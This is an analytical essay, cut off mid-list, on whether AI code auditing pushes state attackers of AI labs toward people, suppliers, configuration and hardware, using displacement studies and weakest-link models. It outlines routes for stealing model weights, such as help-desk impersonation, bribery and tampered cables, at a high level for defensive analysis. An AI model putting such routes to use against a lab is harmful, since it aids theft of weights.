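# Whether AI code auditing pushes attackers of AI labs toward people, suppliers, configuration and hardware

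## What displacement means and how attackers reach an AI lab

AI systems now find security flaws in software cheaply and in large numbers, and companies that build the most advanced AI models run such systems on their own code. Software with fewer flaws is harder to break into, but an attacker who loses one way in may look for another, so the company may be no harder to rob. Criminologists call it displacement when a prevented attack reappears in another form, by another route or against another target. The question is whether AI code auditing pushes attackers of AI labs from flaws in code toward the labs' staff, suppliers, configuration and hardware, and if so, how much of its new security a lab loses.

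Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to steal a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's restrictions and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, explains that this takes little more than computing power and knowledge of the model's structure. The service has spent months preparing to use a flaw in the program that receives customers' requests to the model. Then the lab orders an AI code audit, in which an AI system searches its code for such flaws, and its engineers fix this one within days. This scenario is close to current practice. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic wrote that it uses its model Claude to review its own code and finds it "extremely effective" at securing its systems, though it was judging its own product. After the fix,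 the intelligence service still has its budget, staff and orders, so the value of the audit depends on what the service does next.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not. For example, a program might reserve space for 64 characters of a user's name but never check the name's length. Someone who sends 500 characters may overwrite neighbouring memory and, with enough care, make the machine run instructions of their choosing. Other vulnerabilities are simpler, such as a page that should require a login but doesn't. An exploit is the input or program that uses a vulnerability. Writing an exploit is separate work from finding the flaw, and many flaws only let an attacker crash the program.

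A patch is corrected code that a program's maker sends out. Typically a researcher finds the flaw and gives the maker the technical details. The public notice usually leaves those details out, partly to make attacks harder, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI changes the balance between attack and defence. But a patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and the same paper lists slow, bureaucratic patching among the habits that attackers will profit from.

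Statistics on hacking distinguish zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is public, from n-days, which they exploit afterwards. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that much of the exploitation companies suffer relies on flaws already known. An audit that finds new flaws therefore addresses only part of the problem.

Sources also define "zero-day" differently. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review, counts only flaws that somebody has maliciously used. RAND's definition includes any flaw that the maker and the wider security community have not yet identified or dealt with. A lab could therefore remove a hundred zero-days by RAND's definition without changing Google's count for the year.

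### The software route and four others

A route is a way of gaining access. The software route, which the intelligence service had planned to take, uses a flaw in code. Attackers can also go through people, suppliers, configuration or hardware, none of which requires a flaw in code.

An attacker taking the people route can simply call the lab's IT help desk, pose as an engineer who has lost a phone, and ask for a new login. The criminal group Scattered Spider targets large companies and their contracted help desks, according to an advisory that the FBI, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and foreign partners updated in July 2025. The people route also includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy among the job applicants.

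An attacker who goes through a supplier uses the access that the lab has given that supplier. For example, a contractor who tests unreleased models may have an account on the lab's systems, and an attacker could break into the contractor's office network and log in from there.

Configuration means the settings of systems that otherwise work as designed. For example, someone at the lab might copy the weights for an experiment and leave the folder open to every employee or to the whole internet.

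Hardware attacks start from a physical device. A visitor could swap the charging cable on a researcher's desk for a doctored one. RAND noted that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An intelligence service could mount a more expensive attack by tampering with equipment before it reaches the data centre.

RAND listed 38 methods of stealing weights, and on a plain reading eight or so depend on a flaw in code. The list doesn't show how often attackers use each method, but *Demystifying the Mythos* cites two sets of figures on breaches at companies in general. Verizon found that attackers exploited a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, abused credentials such as passwords in 22% and used phishing (deceptive messages) in 16%. Mandiant, a security firm that investigates a different set of incidents, ranked exploitation first, at 33%, ahead of stolen credentials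 and phishing. Attackers were therefore already making frequent use of routes that don't depend on flaws in code. Neither set of figures separates out AI labs, which may attract a different mix of attackers from other companies.

These routes overlap. Programmers build software from packages, which are pieces of shared code written by others, and an attacker can publish a malicious package or tamper with a popular one. The package is code, but it enters through a supplier, and it may contain no flaw, since it does what the attacker intended. Configuration is often stored in text files that an AI system can check as it would a program. It can also check source code for passwords that programmers have left there. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026), Google Cloud's advice to companies, recommends scanning for such passwords and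 defending against compromised code libraries.

Doubtful cases can be classified by what the attacker's step depended on. If it needed a programmer's mistake, it belongs to the software route. If it needed an employee's trust, a supplier's access, a wrong setting or a tampered device, it belongs to one of the other routes, even when a code audit might have caught it.

### Attack paths and the attackers who can change them

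Stealing model weights takes more than one step. An attack path is the full sequence of steps from first entry to the attacker's goal, and it may combine several routes. Scattered Spider, for example, is best known for tricking people into giving it access, but the security company Trellix (2023) reported that the group also used a known flaw in an Intel driver, a small program that connects Windows to a piece of hardware, to install its own malicious driver. So a theft that begins with a phone call may still need a vulnerability later, and better code can stop it at that step.

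At a lab the path would probably be longer. The caller with a new login has to get from an ordinary account to one with more rights, then to the servers that hold the weights, and then out again with a file that may run to terabytes. RAND expected that size to make copying easier to notice. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's study of how to protect a lab's research methods, says that real campaigns typically chain techniques from different categories. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* observes that each action also gives defenders a chance to detect the attack.

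Displacement can therefore happen in the middle of an attack. Suppose an attacker plans to get into a laptop through a phone call, then use a software flaw to reach the servers that hold the model weights. If the flaw is fixed, the attacker can still make the phone call but bribe an administrator for the later step. Statistics on how breaches begin would not show this change.

Only some attackers have that freedom. RAND sorted operations into five levels of capacity. The lowest is roughly one person with some training, a few days and up to $1,000. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and RAND put insiders at the same level. The fourth is about 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and state help. The fifth is 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion.

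Displacement applies to capable attackers, meaning state services or well-funded groups that can choose among several routes. This definition covers RAND's top two levels of attacker and the best-organised groups on the third. An amateur who knows only one method cannot switch to another when it stops working.

Labs also seem least ready for capable attackers. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading labs at roughly RAND's third security level, which is adequate against crime syndicates and insiders but not against better-resourced attackers. This is an outsider's estimate, made with little information. Anthropic, for instance, redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid informing attackers about its current protections.

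### Five responses to hardening

The intelligence service that has lost its flaw can respond in five ways, and each leaves the lab with a different level of risk.

An attacker can respond to an audit by giving up. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who concentrate their effort where the expected return justifies it, and an audit lowers that return. But the attacker they describe is a profit-seeking criminal with thousands of possible victims, and a state that wants one particular AI model has fewer substitutes. RAND adds that states maintain reusable tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs them far less than its full price. Giving up is the best result for the lab but probably the least likely response from a state.

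An attacker can spend more to stay on the same route. Charrier and colleagues saw this with mobile phones in 2025, when manufacturers had blocked the simpler exploits and some attackers combined three or more vulnerabilities to get the access they wanted. The lab still faces a software attack, but the attack is more expensive and has more parts that can fail, and fewer groups can afford it.

Attackers can move to other software. A lab depends on much code that it didn't write and may be unable to inspect, from its operating systems to the software on devices that connect remote staff to its network. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to respond to the hardening of browsers and phones by widening their range of targets. They read the low number of browser zero-days in 2025 as a sign that hardening works, but caution that attackers may also have become better at hiding. If attackers do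 move to other software, the lab's risk lies in products that it has to wait for someone else to fix.

An attacker can move to a non-software route, which is the kind of displacement at issue in the debate over AI code auditing. The remaining risk depends on how well the lab guards its other routes. RAND warned that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the rest. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated social engineering (tricking people into giving access), exposed credentials, misconfiguration and software supply-chain attacks as feasible even for amateurs. They rated compromising the hardware supply chain as much harder for low-capacity attackers. Switching to deceiving a help desk is therefore much easier than switching to tampering with chips.

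Anthropic's roadmap describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Taken strictly, this means that hardening anything except the easiest way in adds nothing. But with defence in depth, where an attacker must defeat several layers, each layer has some value.

The service can also choose another victim, perhaps a rival lab with a similar model and no audit. The first lab is then as safe as if the service had given up, but the public is still at risk if the danger lies in what a thief could do with a model that capable, whoever trained it.

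### Measuring displacement

The displacement share is the fraction of attacks prevented on one route that reappear on another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for American police, gives an example in which police action reduces crime in one area by 100 offences and displacement adds 50 in a neighbouring area, for a net reduction of 50. If the areas were attack routes, the displacement share would be 50/100, or one half.

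The five responses count differently in a lab's displacement share. Suppose 100 attempts would have come through software, and 40 still do after the audit because the attackers paid more or found other software. The audit has prevented 60 software attempts. If 30 of those return as bribes and phone calls, the displacement share is again one half. The attackers behind the other 30 gave up or went elsewhere. No real lab could count its serious attackers this precisely, and for a single determined attacker the share is better read as a probability.

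The number of thefts also depends on how often attempts succeed. Let *p* be the chance that a prevented software attack would have succeeded, *q* the chance that an attack on the new route succeeds, and *d* the displacement share. For each prevented attack, the lab avoids *p* thefts on average and suffers *d* × *q* new ones, so it benefits if *d* × *q* is smaller than *p*. If the displacement share is one half, the audit leaves the lab worse off only if the new route succeeds more than twice as often as the old one. An attacker with such a good alternative would presumably have used it already, unless the software route had other advantages, such as letting the attacker work remotely, with nobody on site to arrest.

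This sum treats all thefts as equally harmful, but criminologists call displacement malign when the new offence does more damage than the old. Bribing a researcher could be an example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that valuable research methods can leak in a brief conversation, so the attacker may get the lab's know-how as well as its weights. The opposite of displacement, called diffusion of benefits, also occurs when hardening one target reduces attacks on others that nobody hardened.

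The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses "displacement" only for offenders who change their own behaviour to get around a reduced opportunity. When new offenders fill the places of those who stopped, it calls this replacement. A rise in phone fraud after a wave of code audits would therefore not by itself prove displacement, because some of the callers were already calling before the audits and others may be newcomers. Evidence of displacement has to connect a fall in attacks on one route with a rise on another, ideally by following the same attackers across both.

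## What happened when airports, cars and payment cards were hardened, 1973–2016

Economists and criminologists have been measuring displacement outside computing since the 1970s. They can rarely follow individual offenders, so they mostly compare counts of crimes before and after a new protection appears. Their estimates of how much crime moves range from almost none to all of it, and much of that variation seems to come from differences in who the offenders were.

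### Airports and embassies

In January 1973, US airports began searching all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. Five months later, Time's *Eureka Something Works* reported that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner since. Fear of arrest may also have deterred hijackers. William Landes's *An economic study of US aircraft hijacking* (1978) found that the authorities caught 15% of the hijackers of 1968 within a year, 60% of those of 1972 and all of those from 1973 to 1976. But Landes counted hijackings, so his figures would miss any shift to other attacks, such as kidnapping diplomats, by groups that could no longer get guns onto planes.

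Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such switches in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, and combined it with a test of what changed when a policy began. A stripped-down equation for kidnappings would be:

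*k*ₜ = *a* + *b* *k*ₜ₋₁ + *c* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g* *D*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *k* and *h* are the numbers of kidnappings and hijackings, *t* is the quarter, *D* is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards, and *e* is whatever the equation doesn't predict. The other letters are constants the economists estimate from the data. A positive *g* means that kidnappings rose by more than expected from the earlier pattern of attacks. It doesn't prove that would-be hijackers did the kidnapping, and *g* would also include the effect of anything else that changed in early 1973.

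Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) increased. Diplomatic incidents also fell, so some of the benefit spread beyond hijackings. Fortified embassies suffered fewer barricade missions in the long run, but assassinations rose. Bocchino explains in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article, that attackers went after embassy staff outside the grounds.

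The embassies are probably the closest historical match to the worry about AI labs, since governments hardened the buildings and attackers turned to the people who worked in them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports Sandler's conclusion that this shift from facilities to people may have led to fewer incidents but greater human harm.

In Bocchino's article, Enders says displacement cancelled all of the gain, with other complex attacks replacing hijackings one for one. A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley, which pooled five studies of airport security, found a similar result. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works against crime, reports the review's results as about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. Taken at face value, that is a displacement share of slightly more than one.

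The figure is less reliable than it looks. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not five independent tests. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant, so the net effect could be a modest gain or a modest loss. Counting incidents also gives a kidnapping the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner.

### Burglary and other everyday crime

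Everyday crime seems to move much less. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which removes opportunities for crime through measures such as better locks and lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, only 102 of more than 200 evaluations had looked for displacement or diffusion. Those 102 contained 574 checks, and two reviewers independently recorded whether each was consistent with either effect. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center adds that where crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the gain from the measures.

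The 26% is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of crimes displaced. A project that pushed one burglary in a hundred into the next street counts the same as one that pushed ninety. Such reviews also depend on what the original evaluators recorded. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, complain that earlier reviewers often had only an author's remark that displacement had or hadn't appeared.

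Protecting one area can also reduce crime nearby, an effect called diffusion of benefits, because offenders often don't know exactly where the protection ends. If the police watch four streets, a burglar may avoid ten. The national evaluation of New Deal for Communities, a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods, found virtually no displacement of crime to surrounding areas and fairly widespread diffusion of benefits, according to *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions*.

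To put a size on these effects, Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed the weighted displacement quotient. It compares three areas: the one that received the protection (*A*), a buffer zone around it where displaced crime might land (*B*), and a control area that neither should affect (*C*). With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the formula is:

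WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

The denominator is the change in the protected area relative to the control, and the numerator is the same measure for the buffer. The quotient is only worth calculating if the protected area improved, which makes the denominator negative. A positive quotient then indicates diffusion, and a negative one indicates displacement. If the quotient is below −1, displacement has more than cancelled the gain.

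Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 80 in a protected estate, stay at 100 in the surrounding streets, and fall from 1,000 to 800 in the rest of the city. The numerator is 100/800 − 100/1,000, or 0.025, and the denominator is 80/800 − 200/1,000, or −0.1. The quotient is −0.25, so displacement cancelled a quarter of the gain.

The number of burglaries in the surrounding streets did not change. But burglary fell by a fifth across the city, so those streets had 20 more burglaries than the 80 expected, and the estate had 80 fewer than the 160 expected.

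The same calculation would work for attack routes in principle. *A* would be software attacks on the labs that audit their code, *B* attacks on those labs through people or suppliers, and *C* attacks on similar companies that AI audits don't affect. Companies for *C* would be hard to find, because audits also fix flaws in shared software that nearly every company runs.

### Engine immobilisers

Car theft offers a cleaner test. An engine immobiliser prevents hot-wiring by stopping a car from starting without its own key. The European Union required one in every new car sold from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. The rule depended on when a car was built, regardless of how often thieves stole that model, so older and newer versions of the same car make a good comparison.

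In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used records of all cars stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 to calculate theft rates for 24 models by car age and year. They estimated the immobiliser's effect on theft, controlling for model, age, calendar year and year of manufacture. To test for displacement, they checked whether thefts of cars without the device rose once protected versions were on the road.

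The theft rate of protected cars was an estimated 72% lower, while thefts of unprotected cars rose 26%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gave a net reduction of 46%. By this calculation, thefts shifting to older cars offset roughly a third of the gain.

That third is a rough figure, partly because the percentages behind it are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which match percentages closely only when they are small. Converted exactly, a coefficient of −0.72 is a fall of 51%, −0.46 a fall of 37% and +0.26 a rise of 30%. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. The subtraction also treats protected and unprotected cars as equally numerous, although the protected group was growing every year and the unprotected group was shrinking as older cars were scrapped. The displacement estimate was also imprecise, with a standard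 error half its size.

Still, the study measures both the crime that was made harder and the crime that may have replaced it, which many evaluations don't. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) found that US thefts of cars with immobilisers fell 80% relative to a matched group of other cars. If thieves moved to the other cars, the 80% includes that displacement as well as any thefts prevented.

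The effect also varied widely by type of car. The immobiliser cut thefts of city cars and other cheap models by about half, on the exact conversion. For compact and mid-size cars the fall was under 30%, and for executive cars it was about 15%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Police investigators similarly said that people who wanted a joyride or a lift home after a night out gave up more easily than professionals who stole to sell. The device therefore had the least effect on executive cars, which had been about four times as likely as city cars to be stolen before it was introduced.

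Some professional thieves stole the key first, from a house, a car showroom or a jacket in a restaurant, and others took the car away on a flatbed truck. Stealing a key from someone's jacket is roughly equivalent to attacking an AI lab through its people. Thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key only about ten years after the device appeared. Van Ours and Vollaard think only a minority of thieves switched methods, but their evidence is anecdotes and the lasting drop in theft.

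They found no sign of a shift to motorcycles either, because Dutch motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995. In Britain, by contrast, motorcycle thefts held steady after 1999 while car thefts fell sharply, according to a report summarised by Russell Webster, who writes a blog on drugs and crime. The report's explanation, which does not require displacement, is that a thief can carry a motorcycle away without starting it.

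### Chip cards

The result for payment cards was closer to the one for airports. Cards with chips are harder to copy than cards with magnetic stripes. In October 2015 new rules on who pays for fraud gave American shops a reason to accept chips, and the share of in-person card spending that used them rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Chips don't protect purchases made online or by phone, where the buyer only has to supply the card number.

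Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, surveyed the card networks for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and found fraud moving in opposite directions:

| Type of fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All in-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| of which mostly counterfeit cards | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
| All remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
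| New cards obtained under a false identity | $0.21 billion | $0.36 billion |

Total fraud losses barely changed as a share of card spending, going from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100. In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion and remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Dividing the rise by the fall would give a displacement share of about 1.5, but thieves can't move more fraud than they gave up, so something else must also have increased remote fraud.

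Growth that was already under way is an obvious candidate. In a separate survey of banks, Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person and remote fraud each grew by about 18% a year between 2012 and 2015, before chips were common. If that growth had continued, in-person fraud would have reached about $4.3 billion in 2016 and remote fraud about $4.0 billion. Actual in-person fraud was $1.4 billion lower and actual remote fraud about $0.6 billion higher, which gives a displacement share of roughly 0.4.

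This calculation is crude because it mixes two surveys with different methods and assumes that a three-year trend would have continued. But it shows how much the answer depends on what would have happened without the chips. The same problem arises when comparing attacks on AI labs before and after an audit. Gerdes and colleagues caution against inferring much from two years of data.

### What makes attackers switch

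An attacker's commitment probably matters most. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) estimated how various measures changed the risk of a new hijacking attempt, separating terrorists from other hijackers, such as those seeking money or passage to another country. Metal detectors and checkpoint guards made new attempts less likely overall, but the measures significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. This fits the pattern in car theft, where the joyriders gave up and the professionals mostly carried on.

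Criminals can switch targets or methods more easily when a close substitute is available. A fraudster who buys stolen card details can often use them online instead of copying them onto a card, so a chip blocks only one way of using them. A joyrider who can't start a new car may find an old one parked next to it. Van Ours and Vollaard suspect that a voluntary scheme would have left easily stolen cars on the road for longer, and that the immobiliser worked as well as it did partly because the rule covered every new car.

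Attackers' skills also limit their choice. Knowing how to hot-wire a car did not prepare thieves to reprogram an engine, and most apparently never learned. But skills spread, so an estimate of displacement made soon after a protection appears may be too low. Clauset (2010) studied how Palestinian groups chose between forms of attack and found that the relationships between their choices and surrounding conditions often changed over time. Even one set of attackers may therefore have no fixed displacement share.

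If thieves can see which cars are protected, they can steal others instead. In the 1990s Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car, and found that it helped even owners who had never bought one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. AI code audits are also hard to see from outside. Attackers may know that labs run audits but not which flaws the labs have fixed, so they may give up on some software that nobody has checked.

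### From car thieves to intelligence services

The reassuring figures are mostly about opportunists. In *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, the European Crime Prevention Network, or EUCPN (2022), argues that many offenders stop when a measure removes an easy target. One reason it gives is that much crime clusters in particular places, such as an industrial estate that empties after work. A burglar there takes whatever the opportunity offers, but a state service that wants one lab's model weights has already chosen its target and will look for a way to reach it.

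Terrorist groups are a better comparison, but they can choose among targets. A group seeking publicity may get as much from a kidnapping in another country as from a hijacking. The state service can't attack an embassy instead of the lab, but it can choose another route into the lab. A bribed engineer can deliver exactly the same file as a software exploit, so the two methods are nearly perfect substitutes in what they yield, though they differ in cost, speed and the risk of arrest.

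A lack of skills also limits an individual more than an organisation. A thief who hot-wired cars had to learn a new trade, but an intelligence service that already employs both hackers and recruiters of spies can give the job to different staff. For a determined service, displacement is therefore likely to be closer to the one-for-one exchange that Enders described than to the one-third that van Ours and Vollaard found for cars.

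The result could be better for the lab than that suggests, for two reasons. Some types of attack rise and fall together, as hijackings and diplomatic incidents did in 1973. A call to the help desk is also less useful to an attacker if an audit has removed the flaw needed for the next step.

The other is that a displaced attack can fail. The Dutch theft records and the American fraud surveys count only crimes that succeeded, so they measure something closer to *d* × *q*/*p*, the number of new successes for each success prevented, than to *d*, the displacement share of attempts. For a thief who moves from a new car to an old one, *q* and *p* are probably similar. For a state that moves from exploiting software to bribing an engineer, they may be very different, and no study of airports, cars or payment cards can supply that *q*.

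## Models of the weakest link and of layered defence, 1983–2011

The studies of airports, cars and payment cards measured how much crime moved, but they don't show what protecting one route is worth when attackers can choose another. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this problem using both the weakest-link view and defence in depth. The weakest-link view applies when an attacker can choose among routes, and defence in depth applies when the attacker has to complete several steps in sequence. Most real attacks involve both a choice of routes and a sequence of steps.

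### Dikes and city walls

The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the term "weakest link" in 1983 for a ring of dikes around an island, according to Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*. The sea floods the island through the lowest dike, so building the others higher is useless. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original paper, gives the formula:

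*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Here *x*ᵢ is what person *i* contributes, and *X* is the protection that everybody gets.

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, which depend on the work of many programmers and administrators. Varian compared three ways of defending a city. If the defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up (total effort). If it depends on the wall's lowest point, only the smallest effort counts (weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, only the largest effort counts (best shot), which is an extreme form of layered defence.

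These rules also affect how hard people work. Varian gives each person a benefit *v* if the system holds and a cost *c* for each unit of effort. Under total effort or best shot, the person with the highest *v*/*c* does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest link, nobody gains by working harder than the least careful person, so the person with the lowest *v*/*c* sets everyone's level of effort. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A contractor with access to an AI lab's systems may lose little if someone steals the lab's model, so under the weakest link the contractor's level of care could limit the security of the whole lab.

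### An attacker who picks the cheapest route

The sea doesn't look for the lowest dike, but an intruder does. Suppose any one of *n* routes is enough, the attacker knows what each would cost, and *c*₁ is the cheapest, *c*₂ the next cheapest and so on. The cost of an attack is then:

*C* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ) = *c*₁

If the defender raises the cost of the cheapest route by Δ, *C* rises by Δ or by *c*₂ − *c*₁, whichever is smaller, because the attacker switches to the second-cheapest route once that route costs less. Making any other route more expensive does not change *C*.

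In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) works through the example of a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person better, a bribe might cost $80,000. The cheapest such attack then costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead. The higher pay therefore adds only $40,000 to the cost of robbing the safe, and it exposes an employee to violence.

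Schneier's other example is PGP, a program that encrypts email. Users worried about whether to choose keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits. A longer key makes the encryption harder to break, but it adds almost no security because a spy can much more easily install a program that records what the user types.

Raising the cost of an attack prevents it only if the new cost exceeds what the attacker will pay. Schneier notes that if the contents of a safe are worth $100,000, its owner need only worry about attacks that cost less. But the owner has to deal with all of those, because a thief needs only one. Very few attacks are too expensive for an intelligence service that would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a theft.

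Varian reaches a similar conclusion by adding an opponent who tries to make the system fail. The result depends on each side's cost of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attempts. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps trying. A state that badly wants a model, and already owns the tools to steal it, probably has a low ratio.

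A defender with a limited budget should spend it on the route that is cheapest for an attacker until that route costs as much as the next cheapest, then raise the cost of both together. Suppose three routes cost an attacker $1 million, $2 million and $4 million, and each dollar spent defending a route adds a dollar to its cost. The first $1 million of defence raises the cost of the cheapest attack by $1 million. The next $4 million is split between two routes, so it raises that cost by only $2 million. After that, the defender has to split every dollar among all three routes.

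In 2007 the political scientist Robert Powell analysed the related problem of how a government divides its resources among sites that a strategic terrorist group might attack. The sites differ in value, so the government tries to minimise the most that the terrorists can expect to gain from attacking any one of them. A small, unimportant site may deserve no protection. Routes into an AI lab are different, because even an obscure route can lead to the same model weights as a major one.

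By this rule, a lab should stop spending on code security once a phone call to the help desk is an easier way in. It might reasonably continue if an audit costs very little, but in the weakest-link model doing so adds no security.

### Waiting to see what attackers choose

Defenders rarely know which route is cheapest for an attacker. Böhme and Moore (2010) summarise their iterated weakest link model, introduced a year earlier, in which the defender can learn this from being attacked. The defender ranks the possible attacks by expected cost, but the true costs differ from the expected ones by a random amount. In each round, the defender chooses which attacks to block. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable, and the defender can block that attack in the next round.

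Their main example has an asset worth $1 million that earns 5%, and 25 possible attacks. The expected cost of the cheapest is $15,000, each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The results depend on how uncertain the defender is and on whether the defender can add protection later:

| Level of uncertainty | Defences, if chosen once and for all | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, if the defender can add more | Rounds with an attack |
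|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest attacks, and none of the others is worth carrying out. With a little uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to buy defences buys an extra one to be safe. A defender who can wait buys fewer and suffers more attacks, but gets a return of 52.8% rather than 31.2%, because less money is spent blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance gives up on defence, since almost any defence is likely to be in the wrong place.

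British banks faced this uncertainty when they introduced cards with chips and PINs. They correctly predicted that domestic losses from lost and stolen cards would fall. But Böhme and Moore report that fraud on purchases made without the card rose much more than the banks had forecast, and that criminals also began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. After criminals had attacked online payments, many banks gave customers devices that check PINs for those payments.

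Waiting makes sense in this model because each attack costs only 2.5% of the asset's value. At uncertainty level 1, attacks occur in 6.1% of rounds and cost the patient defender an average of about $1,500 a round, while the asset earns $50,000 a round. If each attack destroyed the asset's full $1 million value, the expected loss at the same frequency would be $61,000 a round, more than the asset earns.

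The theft of model weights is closer to this second case. A lab can't recall a copied file the way it can replace a stolen password, and closing the route the thief used protects only later models. Böhme and Moore also leave out harm to the public, which could be most of the damage if a thief misuses the model. A lab can still learn from failed attempts, thefts at other companies and testers it pays to break in, but it can't sensibly wait for a real theft to find its weakest link.

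The defender can also reduce its uncertainty in advance. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated model to include secure software engineering, which gives the defender a better idea of where the vulnerabilities are and makes attacks more expensive. An AI code audit should do both. But the lab learns little from an audit about which employees would take a bribe or which suppliers are careless, so it may keep spending on software simply because that is the risk it can measure.

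The iterated model also assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge, which real attackers lack. An attacker who wrongly thinks a well-guarded route is easy will waste time on it, so hardening a route that isn't the easiest still has some value. A state service with months to study a lab will probably make fewer of these mistakes than a criminal group in a hurry.

### Why most weak links are never attacked

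Many internet users choose bad passwords and ignore basic precautions. If the weakest-link view applied to everyone, most users should have been robbed by now, yet most seem to come to no harm in a given year. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argued that internet criminals attack huge numbers of people at once, and an attack has to make a profit across all of them.

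Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of a dog. Anyone who learns the name can empty the account. But if finding out a dog's name takes $2 worth of work, and one name in 1,000 opens an account with $500 in it, an attacker who researches 1,000 people spends $2,000 to steal $500. The weak link is real, but searching for it loses money. They conclude that mass attackers face a sum-of-effort defence, in which the combined care of all users determines whether an attack is profitable.

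This is little comfort to anyone an attacker has singled out. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, also by Herley, distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which require work on each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are much more valuable than average and easy to recognise. The leading AI labs fit that description because they are well known and a single file holds much of what a thief would want.

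Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that protecting against every attack is appropriate in "high-assurance settings", but argues that it makes no sense for two billion ordinary users. A lab that worries about states is in a high-assurance setting. It may have weak links that no criminal has bothered to use, and the absence of past attacks on them is weak evidence of what a state would do. The economics could also change for everyone else if AI systems let attackers research each victim with little effort.

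### The kill chain

Defence in depth starts from the fact that getting in is only part of a theft. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided an intrusion into seven phases, which they called the intrusion kill chain. All three worked at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer that foreign spies had repeatedly targeted.

1. In reconnaissance, the intruder chooses targets and studies them, for example by collecting email addresses.
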